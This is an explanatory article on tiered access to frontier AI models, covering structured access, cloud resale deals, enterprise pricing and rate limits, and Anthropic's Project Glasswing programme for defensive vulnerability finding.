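# Tiered access to frontier AI models through enterprise, cloud and government arrangements

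## What it means to have different levels of access to an AI model

Tiered access to an AI model means that different users get different models, safeguards, start dates, capacity or contract terms. It matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available at the time. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it), released their strongest systems this way. A small group of users got access earlier or with fewer restrictions, while everyone else got it later, with more restrictions, or not at all. Developers mostly decide who gets what access, but cloud companies make some of these decisions, and since June 2026 the US government has made others.

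### Hosted access

A trained model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights, together with the software that runs it. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can use the model as they like. Developers therefore keep the weights of their most capable models on their own servers or those of a cloud partner, and sell access to the models. A customer types into an app, or has a program send text through an application programming interface (API), and the server returns an answer without sending the weights.

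Hosting a model lets the developer intervene at several points. Each request comes from an account, so the host knows roughly who is asking and which models that account may use. The server counts the request against the account's limits. A safeguard classifier, a separate system that flags requests in risky fields, may block the request or pass it to a weaker model. After the model answers, the host may keep the exchange and later look for patterns that no single request would reveal. If it finds abuse, it can close the account.

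*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares structured access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, because the user gets the tool without the information needed to rebuild it. The paper divides the host's controls into two kinds. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering or copying the system to get around the use controls. Use controls do little without them, because a user with the weights can retrain the model to remove its built-in restrictions.

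Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists among the distinctive properties of such models that the developer can neither rescind access nor monitor use. A company that hosts a model can do both quickly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two "Mythos-class" models, meaning models at the capability level of the Claude Mythos Preview it had announced in April. It suspended both three days later, according to the notice on its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the company did so to comply with a government directive against use by foreign nationals.

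The host's control is incomplete. A customer can train a new model on the old one's answers, and query quotas only slow this down. A partner that supplies the computers does not necessarily control access either. According to AWS's *Rate limits*, Anthropic itself manages customers' rate limits on one of Amazon's Claude services.

### Six things that vary between tiers

- Which model: Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as generally available, so that any customer who accepts the standard terms can use it, and Claude Mythos 5.2 as open to approved partners only.
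- Which safeguards: Fable 5 came with protections against hacking and sensitive biology requests, while Anthropic lifted some safeguards on Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported.
- How early: when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, only customers whom the Trump administration had approved could use it, according to O'Brien.
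- How much capacity: Anthropic's *Rate limits* allows an organisation on the "Start" tier to send Fable 5.2 up to 500,000 input tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, and one on the "Scale" tier 4 million.
- Where the model runs: a customer can ask for processing in the United States only, and under Anthropic's *Service tiers* each token then uses up 1.1 tokens of any capacity the customer has reserved.
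- On what contract terms: Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for at least 30 days by default, but gives eligible customers a temporary option of zero data retention, a term under which the provider stores neither.

The terms of access vary independently, so two customers of the same model can be in different positions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the free plan excludes Fable, Pro subscribers pay for each use, and the more expensive Max subscription includes some use. Businesses that connect through the API have monthly spending caps, from $500 on the Start tier to $200,000 on the Scale tier, and negotiate anything higher with an account team. Capacity is not guaranteed up to the published limits.

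Permission to use a model is only part of access. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the release of a system from people's ability to use it, which depends on resourcing, usability and utility. For example, a small hospital with an approved account gains little from a list of software flaws if nobody on staff can act on it.

### The usual order of proximity

Users usually fall into roughly the same order of closeness to the developer. The developer's own staff come first, since they work with a model while it is still in development. Government testers come second. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which federal agencies may vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. Selected partners come third, such as the organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws with Mythos Preview. Verified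 users, who prove their identity and purpose to have some safeguards loosened, come next. Enterprise customers with negotiated contracts follow, and then the public on standard terms. Other people and firms have no access because a law, a company policy or the price excludes them.

How widely a model is made available depends, in principle, on what it can do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, recommends promoting lower-risk capabilities broadly, managing access to those in the middle range, and denying access to the most dangerous by default, with exceptions for a few chosen defenders. In the most extreme form of denial by default, only the developer and governments have access.

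Real arrangements often depart from the order. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They had no access to customer data or model architecture, but they still had closer access than any partner. The June directive, by contrast, restricted access for some insiders. It covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, noted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026).

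Large companies can have less access than private individuals, too. When Fable 5 launched, a paying subscriber could select it, but a bank that required zero data retention had to relax that rule or stay on an older model. Anthropic changed its data retention policy less than three months later, after enterprise customers pushed back, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported.

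### Three reasons for one gate

Developers use tiers to prevent misuse, ration scarce computing capacity, and gain a commercial advantage. For example, a developer may want to keep a model that finds software flaws away from criminals. Tiers also let it charge more for better access, reward its largest customers, or keep a strong model from a competitor.

OpenAI has been open for years about its mixed reasons for limiting access. When OpenAI (2020) explained why it offered its new models through an API instead of publishing them, it gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, the models were too expensive for most organisations to run, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI presented hosting as a way to bring large models within reach of smaller firms, which is not quite an argument from scarcity. But the same expense means that a host must choose whom to serve when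 demand exceeds its computing capacity.

All of these aims require the same tools: accounts tied to known customers, a list of who may use what, usage tracking, and a way to cut off access. A limit on the number of requests, for example, caps the harm a malicious user can do, slows attempts to copy the model through its answers, shares out server capacity, and directs heavy users to the sales team. Anthropic says that its API limits exist "to mitigate misuse and manage capacity". Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* observed that the more selective programmes let both companies restrict dangerous hacking capabilities to defenders while making money from them. Hurel adds that closeness to the US government can itself become a commercial asset for a developer.

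An outsider who is refused access learns little about the developer's motive. On the Start tier, the limit on input tokens per minute for Fable 5.2 is a quarter of the limit for Claude Opus 5.5. That could reflect a shortage of servers, caution about a riskier model, or a wish to sell larger contracts. The way a restriction changes over time is better evidence. A restriction caused by lack of capacity should loosen when new data centres open. One meant to prevent misuse should keep out a dangerous applicant who offers to pay more and admit a harmless one who cannot pay much. If access instead depends on the size of the contract, or excludes the developer's competitors, the motive is probably mostly commercial.

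### From GPT-2 to structured access

Tiered access is older than the models that made it controversial. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared deceptive and abusive uses, and published a much smaller version instead. In May, according to an update to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two largest versions with selected partners in AI and security research. OpenAI called publishing in steps "staged release", which was meant to give people time to study each version before the next, and called giving partners access "partnership-based sharing". It published the full model nine months after the first announcement. OpenAI said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although academic partners had shown that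 extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

Staged release cannot be reversed. OpenAI could delay the next version of GPT-2 but could not recall one it had already released. Shevlane has other reasons for classing GPT-2 as selective disclosure of information rather than structured access. Holding back the larger versions was a very imprecise way to control use, because the smaller ones were weaker in general, not only at the risky tasks. OpenAI also had no controls to stop users from modifying the versions they downloaded.

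From June 2020, people had to apply to use GPT-3 through a private trial of OpenAI's API. Before a product built on the model could go live, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended and risky it was and who would use it, and OpenAI could terminate access afterwards. By September, it had received tens of thousands of applications for access (OpenAI, 2020). That month it also agreed to license the model to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, while other companies still had to apply.

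Shevlane's 2022 paper named the approach "structured access", meaning a controlled interaction between user and system that the developer designs to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from getting around the restrictions. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and pointed to a tension between reducing risk and concentrating power. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adopts the principle that access should be narrower and more conditional for more capable and autonomous systems.

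### Fairness and accountability

The fairness of an access arrangement depends on whether it treats similar applicants alike and on who is harmed by exclusion. Which applicants count as similar depends on why access is restricted. If the reason is to prevent misuse, applicants' purposes and security should matter, but their budgets should not. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes ranking defenders by their ability to use a powerful tool securely and by their importance to society or to the wider security system. A developer who applied that standard consistently would treat similar applicants alike, but the harm from exclusion could still fall unfairly. Most small businesses would be left without access, while facing attackers who may get similar capabilities from open-weight models or by theft.

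Accountability depends on whether the decision-maker must give reasons, follow known rules and answer to anyone, such as a regulator, a court or an appeals body. Hurel similarly challenges both companies and governments to say who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what people excluded from a tier can do about it.

Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access centralises power in developers' hands, and offered two replies. The first is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules within which developers grant access. The second is that open release does not distribute power in the sense that matters, because it leaves each person free to use the technology but gives nobody a say in how others use it. The second reply has some force against the claim that downloadable weights make AI democratic, but it does not show that developers should be the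 ones who decide how others use AI. Shevlane needs the outside rules from the first reply to justify that, and four years later Hurel still found access standards fragmented and ad hoc.

Fairness is also distinct from accountability. A developer that admitted applicants by secret lottery would treat them all alike but answer to no one. A developer that published a rule that its largest customers always come first, explained every refusal and heard every appeal would be accountable, but small applicants would still have good grounds to call the rule unfair.

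## Cloud partnerships and enterprise contracts

Two businesses can get different access to the same model even if no developer considers either one a risk. One may rent its servers from a cloud company that does not sell the model yet, while the other may have paid for faster service. These differences come from ordinary sales arrangements and would exist without any safety rule.

Businesses buy frontier models in two main ways: directly from the developer, or from a cloud company that resells them alongside the servers and storage the business already rents. The three largest clouds are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. AWS sells models through its Bedrock service, and Microsoft through Foundry. Buying through a cloud company often suits a large business because its security staff have already approved the supplier and the cost appears on an existing bill.

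### OpenAI's move beyond Azure

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the two companies had an exclusive partnership until April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). A business could still buy from OpenAI directly, but Azure was the only large cloud provider that could resell OpenAI's commercial models. A company that ran everything on AWS therefore needed a second contract, with either OpenAI or Microsoft, to use OpenAI's models, and could not pay for them with money it had already committed to spend with Amazon.

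Microsoft's exclusivity loosened in stages. In October 2025 a new agreement let OpenAI run non-API products on other clouds, according to a timeline on index.vn. In November OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract for computing capacity from AWS, but Amazon still could not resell OpenAI's models because Microsoft kept its rights over the API.

The two arrangements conflicted in February 2026, when Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The conditions included making AWS the exclusive host of an OpenAI product called Frontier and of "stateful" technology, which keeps track of work from one request to the next. Microsoft objected the same day. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50B Amazon deal*, it maintained that Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" API calls, which are handled independently of one another, even when the calls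 came from a collaboration with Amazon. It added that Frontier would also stay on Azure. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on 27 April, allowing OpenAI to sell all its products on any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products still reach Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI will also continue paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft had said in February that its rights lasted until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, a milestone with no agreed definition, but the amended agreement replaced that limit with these dates.

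On 28 April, Amazon opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and the coding agent Codex on Bedrock, as Doolpa's *OpenAI Models, Codex and Managed Agents Land on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reported. All three were generally available there by 1 June. Amazon charged the same prices for the models as OpenAI and counted usage toward customers' existing AWS spending commitments.

OpenAI launched its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, first to a limited group of organisations. OpenAI promised that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days, as would customers of its own API, Azure and Bedrock. The model became generally available on Bedrock on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

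Microsoft's right to go first therefore gave it a lead of five days at most, and no lead at all for some customers. It began offering Astra on launch day, but only through what it called a Limited Access Program, so a business outside that programme may well have got the model sooner from Amazon.

Google Cloud customers waited longest for access. OpenAI and Google announced their arrangement on 21 October, nearly seven weeks after Astra's launch. It began as an invite-only preview in which participants could use the models for development and internal testing but not in live products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026).

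### Anthropic on three clouds

Anthropic spread its sales across more cloud providers. *Future in motion* (Muppidi and Huang) reported that Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which spent much of the money on their cloud services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all now resell Claude. When Anthropic signed a larger agreement with Amazon in April 2026, it described AWS as its main cloud provider. It kept selling through Google and Microsoft, so it could call Claude the only frontier model available on the three largest clouds.

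The April agreement also gave AWS customers a second way to buy Claude. Besides Bedrock, they can use the Claude Platform on AWS, which works with their existing AWS account and billing but includes more of Anthropic's own features. Two AWS customers can therefore use the same model with different tools.

Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic's fees to all its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, when its whole sales and marketing budget was $120 million. Cloud sales came to about $7.8 billion, so the clouds kept at most a little over a third of what customers paid.

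Anthropic has a reason to steer customers towards buying from it directly, because it keeps more of the money, while each cloud company may prefer to sell them its own models or those of a rival developer in which it has a stake. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies could see its prices and commercial terms, and could favour their own models.

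### One model by three routes

OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, but the earlier model is still on sale and shows how much the choice of seller can matter. The table draws on Microsoft's launch notice, AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* and, for direct sales, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an independent reference page.

| | OpenAI directly | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
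| Start | 3 September for selected organisations, others in the following days | 3 September, through the Limited Access Program | 8 September, for all customers |
| Where data can stay | US, EU, UK and seven other countries | US only, or no restriction | US only, or no restriction |
| Data terms | 30-day retention; zero data retention if OpenAI approves | No training on prompts or outputs | Customer controls access and audits use with AWS tools |
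| Missing features | None listed | Launched with standard service only | No priority, discounted "Flex" or reserved service |

Price does not distinguish these routes. Classmethod's *I Tried Out OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, Now Generally Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found that Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens on both OpenAI's API and Bedrock. Microsoft charged the same. Both clouds charged 10% more to keep requests inside the United States.

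Location is a bigger difference. A German company can call Astra from AWS's Frankfurt region, but AWS may process the request anywhere in the world because it offers no European routing for the model. If the company's rules require data to stay in the EU, it has to buy from OpenAI directly. Within the United States, one of Bedrock's two connection points for Astra works only in Oregon. When Classmethod's tester tried the same connection point in Virginia, the request returned a message that the model did not exist.

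Microsoft's and AWS's announcements of Astra did not mention any way to use it with looser cyber safeguards. Anthropic specifies where its verification programme for security professionals works. The conditions below come from its *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026.

| Where the customer buys Claude | Does verified access work there? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic directly | Yes |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Yes, after the customer links its AWS account |
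| Amazon Bedrock | Only for customers with an exemption from data retention |
| Google Cloud | Yes, after the customer links each project and agrees to share data with Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Yes, after the customer links its Azure subscription |
| Other companies' apps | Only if the app supports the programme, and never at the highest level |

The programme is restricted on Bedrock because Anthropic normally requires that its staff can review conversations flagged by its automated systems, and Bedrock does not support such reviews yet. Only customers who already have an exemption from data retention can use the programme there. Approved customers without one, such as a small security firm, can switch to the Claude Platform on AWS. On any outside cloud, customers get access to the Mythos models about five business days after approval.

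### What an enterprise contract buys

In many enterprise contracts, the customer commits to spending a minimum amount over a set period, usually in return for a discount. A customer with such a contract can use its Anthropic discount on a cloud platform by accepting a private offer in that platform's marketplace. Customers can also use existing cloud spending commitments to buy AI. CNA's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* reported that Google's customers, like Amazon's, would be able to put their commitments toward OpenAI's models. A company that has committed to more cloud spending than it needs can use the surplus this way, whereas a company with no commitment has to spend additional money.

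Reserved capacity is computing power that the provider sets aside for one customer, who pays for it whether or not they use it. It is closer to a guaranteed minimum, whereas a higher rate limit only increases how much the customer may send.

Customers can often raise their rate limits by spending more or by asking. AWS, for example, sets default quotas partly by payment history and accepts requests for increases. How much a customer can use within a quota also depends on how the provider counts tokens. For Astra on one Bedrock connection, each output token counts as ten toward the quota, so customers who need long answers reach the limit much sooner.

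TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at a normal price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An optional fast mode, a form of priority processing, costs twice as much and produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly. Customers who can wait for their answers pay half price for batch processing.

OpenAI also ties speed to the subscription. When it released GPT-6.2, Pro subscribers paying $200 a month got "Ultrafast" mode only for Sol, the cheaper model. Eligible enterprise customers and Pro subscribers paying $500 a month also got it for the flagship, Astra, as Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reported.

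Customers need approval as well as money to get zero data retention. It matters most to banks, hospitals and law firms, whose duties of confidentiality may prevent them from letting a supplier store their data.

Some customers also get early previews, such as those on Bedrock in April and Google Cloud in October. Even if a company can't use a preview in live products, it can finish its testing and security checks before its competitors can start.

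### A 50-person firm and a bank

Anthropic's published prices and limits illustrate these terms. Suppose employees use Fable 5.2 through the API, and a typical request contains 5,000 tokens of input, roughly the length of a long report, and produces a 500-token answer. The input costs 4 cents and the output 2 cents, so each request costs 6 cents.

A firm with 50 employees starts on the Start tier, which caps spending at $500 a month. That pays for about 8,300 requests, or roughly eight per employee per working day. The firm's rate limit of 500,000 input tokens a minute allows 100 requests a minute, or two per employee. At that rate, the firm would reach its monthly spending cap in less than an hour and a half.

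Eight requests a day may be enough for office work, but not for programming. A coding agent that reads 2 million tokens a day costs $16 a day in input alone, unless the provider can reuse text it has already processed and charge less for it. Two programmers with such agents would use up the firm's monthly allowance in about 16 working days. The firm would then have to move to a higher tier, use a cheaper model or stop until the next month.

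A bank with 20,000 employees who use the model at the same rate of eight requests a day would spend about $201,600 a month. This is slightly more than the Scale tier's $200,000 cap, so the bank would have to negotiate with Anthropic's account team. Its speed limit is also tighter for its size. The Scale tier allows 4 million input tokens a minute, or 800 requests, which is one request per employee every 25 minutes. If a third of the day's requests arrived in the first hour of work, the bank would exceed that limit with about 890 requests a minute.

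The bank can solve this by reserving capacity. It needs about 4.4 million input tokens a minute for the morning peak. If it requires processing in the United States, where each token counts as 1.1 against a reservation, it must reserve about 4.9 million. The account team sets the price, so an outsider cannot tell whether the bank pays more or less per request than the small firm.

Per employee, the published limits give the small firm the same budget as the bank and a much higher speed limit. The bank, however, can negotiate a higher cap, capacity that stays available when servers are busy, and possibly zero data retention. The small firm gets the standard 30-day retention and is not guaranteed even its published limit.

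### Who waited during the shortage

Demand for Claude exceeded supply throughout this period. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). It is harder to establish whether small customers suffered more than large ones.

The clearest evidence concerns free users. Muppidi and Huang reported that when the coding tool Claude Code became popular in 2025, Anthropic lacked the computing power to meet demand, so it limited free use and raised some prices. Free users had no contract to protect them, and higher prices are hardest on people with small budgets.

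Individual subscribers have complained as well. Users of the Claude Max plan sued Anthropic over its promise of "5x or 20x more usage", and a US judge dismissed some claims but allowed key ones to proceed (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*). The judge has not decided whether the advertising was misleading. Even if the subscribers win, the ruling would be about what Anthropic promised, not how it should share out scarce capacity.

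The shortage was widespread among businesses. The research firm Futurum found in November 2026 that, in the previous 30 days, rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude. The figures were 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini, according to the analyst Nick Patience. He gives no separate figures for small and large companies, so the survey doesn't show whether the shortage affected them unequally.

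The argument that shortages hurt smaller businesses more rests mainly on how the contracts work. If a provider has reserved capacity for some customers, a shortage has to fall on the others, and small firms are less likely to be able to afford a reservation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more. The argument is plausible, but the gap would be between customers with and without reservations, and some large companies won't have one.

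Some limits loosened when supply grew, as when Anthropic announced higher usage limits together with a deal for computing capacity from SpaceX. This fits the view that the limits came from a shortage rather than a plan to push customers into larger contracts. The Futurum survey suggests the extra capacity was still not enough.

### The case for reserved capacity

Providers can answer that charging for reserved capacity is ordinary pricing, since hotels and electricity suppliers also charge for guaranteed availability. The customer risks paying for capacity it does not use, and the steady income helps the provider build data centres that eventually serve everyone.

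Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion through 2045 to deals for computing power and chips that it largely cannot cancel, according to Muppidi and Huang. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. This mismatch is a large risk for Anthropic and gives it good reason to reward customers who commit.

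The argument from ordinary pricing is stronger than the argument from expansion. If customers can leave at any time, few can have committed for long enough to finance a data centre. Investors have supplied much of the money instead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October 2026. It raised about $81 billion more when it listed its shares in November. Patience puts its computing bill for the following twelve months at $70 billion. Anthropic could pay that without any customer reservations, but it will need much more revenue to meet its commitments after that.

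The capacity left for customers also depends on how much the developer uses itself. Tom's Hardware estimated that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, while at least 66% went on training, research and internal use. Some of that work benefits customers by producing the next model and making current ones cheaper to run, but the shortage is still partly Anthropic's choice. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides capacity between its own research and its customers, so a small firm whose requests fail at busy times cannot tell whether the capacity went to a bank that had reserved it or to Anthropic's experiments. The firm can usually only buy from another supplier.

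## Project Glasswing: a developer chooses the first users

Businesses that can pay and wait can usually get the newest model eventually through ordinary contracts, but Anthropic chose the users of Claude Mythos Preview itself. On 7 April 2026, it announced that the model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to put it on general sale. Instead, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, a group of companies and nonprofits would use the model to fix important software.

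A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break into a system, steal data or shut the system down. An exploit is a working method of attacking through that flaw, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. Defenders and attackers both start by looking for the flaw. Whoever finds it can report it or attack every machine that lacks the patch.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had already used the model to find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain complete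 control of a machine from an ordinary user account. The software's developers had patched all of these flaws before the announcement.

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: AWS, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 organisations it did not name. Participants shared up to $100 million in credits, or about $2 million each if split equally among the first 50 or so. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times the current price of Fable 5.2.

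Another $4 million, in cash, went to groups that support open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse this software's code, and volunteers often maintain it. The Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million, and two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, received the rest through the Linux Foundation.

*Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the launch a departure from how developers had released proprietary frontier models. OpenAI gave its GPT-2 partners a model to study, whereas Glasswing partners got a tool to use on their own products.

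On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. A week later, the public gained access through Fable 5 to the same underlying model as Mythos 5 for most purposes, but not for the work Glasswing was set up to do.

### How Anthropic chose its partners

In April, Anthropic described the unnamed participants only as organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". It gave more detail in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), explaining that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic and estimating that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The June group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that had little representation in the first group. Many were vendors whose code other organisations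 rely on.

Anthropic applied the figure of 100 million only to "most" partners, so it was not a minimum, and the company did not explain how it made its estimates. The figure still makes sense as a rough guide for software that many people share. If Cisco fixes the software in a router, every customer who installs the update benefits. But by this measure, a small town's water company would rank far below the firm that makes its control software, even though an attacker could harm the town through either.

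New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. Anthropic did not list the requirements in the announcement, so an organisation could not tell in advance whether it would pass or what it would have to improve.

US officials helped bring large banks into the project. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Hours after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called financial executives together to warn them about the model. Several banks, including Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, then began testing it at the officials' urging. All of them would probably have met a test based on the number of people at risk, but Anthropic's published criteria did not list a government recommendation as a way to gain access.

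The US government's role in the programme grew over time. At launch, Anthropic mentioned only "ongoing discussions" with officials about the model's capabilities. Anthropic expanded the programme in June after several weeks of work with the government and others. In October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing into its tiered verification programme, it was reviewing each applicant for the highest tier together with the government.

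Several of the chosen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had commercial ties to Anthropic. But they also maintain some of the world's most widely used software, so a selection based only on security would have included them too. The credits and the choice of the Linux Foundation suggest that ability to pay was not the main criterion.

Outsiders cannot check the selection much further, because neither announcement gives a full list of members, the number of organisations Anthropic turned down, or its reasons. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, but Anthropic did not tell other organisations how to ask for a place or challenge a refusal.

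### What the partners found

Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days and published first results after 45. Its *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) announced that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades on a four-step scale. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which provides network services to websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'.

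These are the partners' own counts, and Anthropic published few details behind them. People who find a vulnerability conventionally keep it private for 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. This is a good reason to withhold details, but it means nobody outside the programme could check the total.

Mozilla's figure is firmer because it includes only vulnerabilities that were fixed. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. However, the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) reports that only three of the 271 warranted a CVE, an entry in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Most of the others may have been minor, but the number of CVEs is an imperfect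 guide to severity because developers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing a notice.

In October, Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. Anthropic's separate scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. About a quarter of the combined total, over 33,000, had a high or critical rating.

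CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that the 129,000 figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic therefore considered it an undercount and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, or more than 600,000 vulnerabilities. If the partners with the most code to search were among those who replied, the others would add much less than that estimate implies. Neither report gives the number of replies or explains who verified the findings.

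The October total also leaves out how many of the flaws the partners fixed. Some signs suggest they fixed many. According to Anthropic, by May a Palo Alto Networks release had contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. Companies can repair their own code as soon as they have the staff.

### The open-source backlog

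Much more information is available about Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details of the flaw. The hash does not reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the original.

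A finding goes through several steps before it makes anyone safer. Claude first identifies a possible flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, rates its severity and writes a report for the software's maintainers. The maintainers write a patch, and users install it. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes at their request.

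The table shows how far the findings had progressed at three points in 2026. It combines Anthropic's totals with counts of the ledger by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. The number of reports for May comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list.

| | May to early June | Late August | Early November |
|---|---|---|---|
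| Candidates from Claude | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 | 5,087 |
| Patches, by Anthropic's count | 75 (serious flaws only) | 421 | 629 |
| Ledger entries with the status "fixed" | 27 | 202 | 217 |

By September, only about a tenth of the candidates had reached a maintainer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck calculated that maintainers had fixed 0.8%. Garrity also noted that 18 of the flaws had already been patched before Anthropic reported them.

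The 0.8% figure is accurate but easy to misread, because it is a share of all candidates, most of which humans had not yet examined. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, or about one in six. The share of reported flaws that have been patched is a fairer measure. By Anthropic's count, it was 12% in November, which is still low, although many of the reports were recent.

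Anthropic's count of patches is also nearly three times the number of fixes in the ledger. Garrity had pointed out a similar mismatch in September and suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger with too little human review. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the dashboard's count as patches that arrived after Anthropic sent its report, but does not explain why the ledger shows so many fewer. It does acknowledge that Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings.

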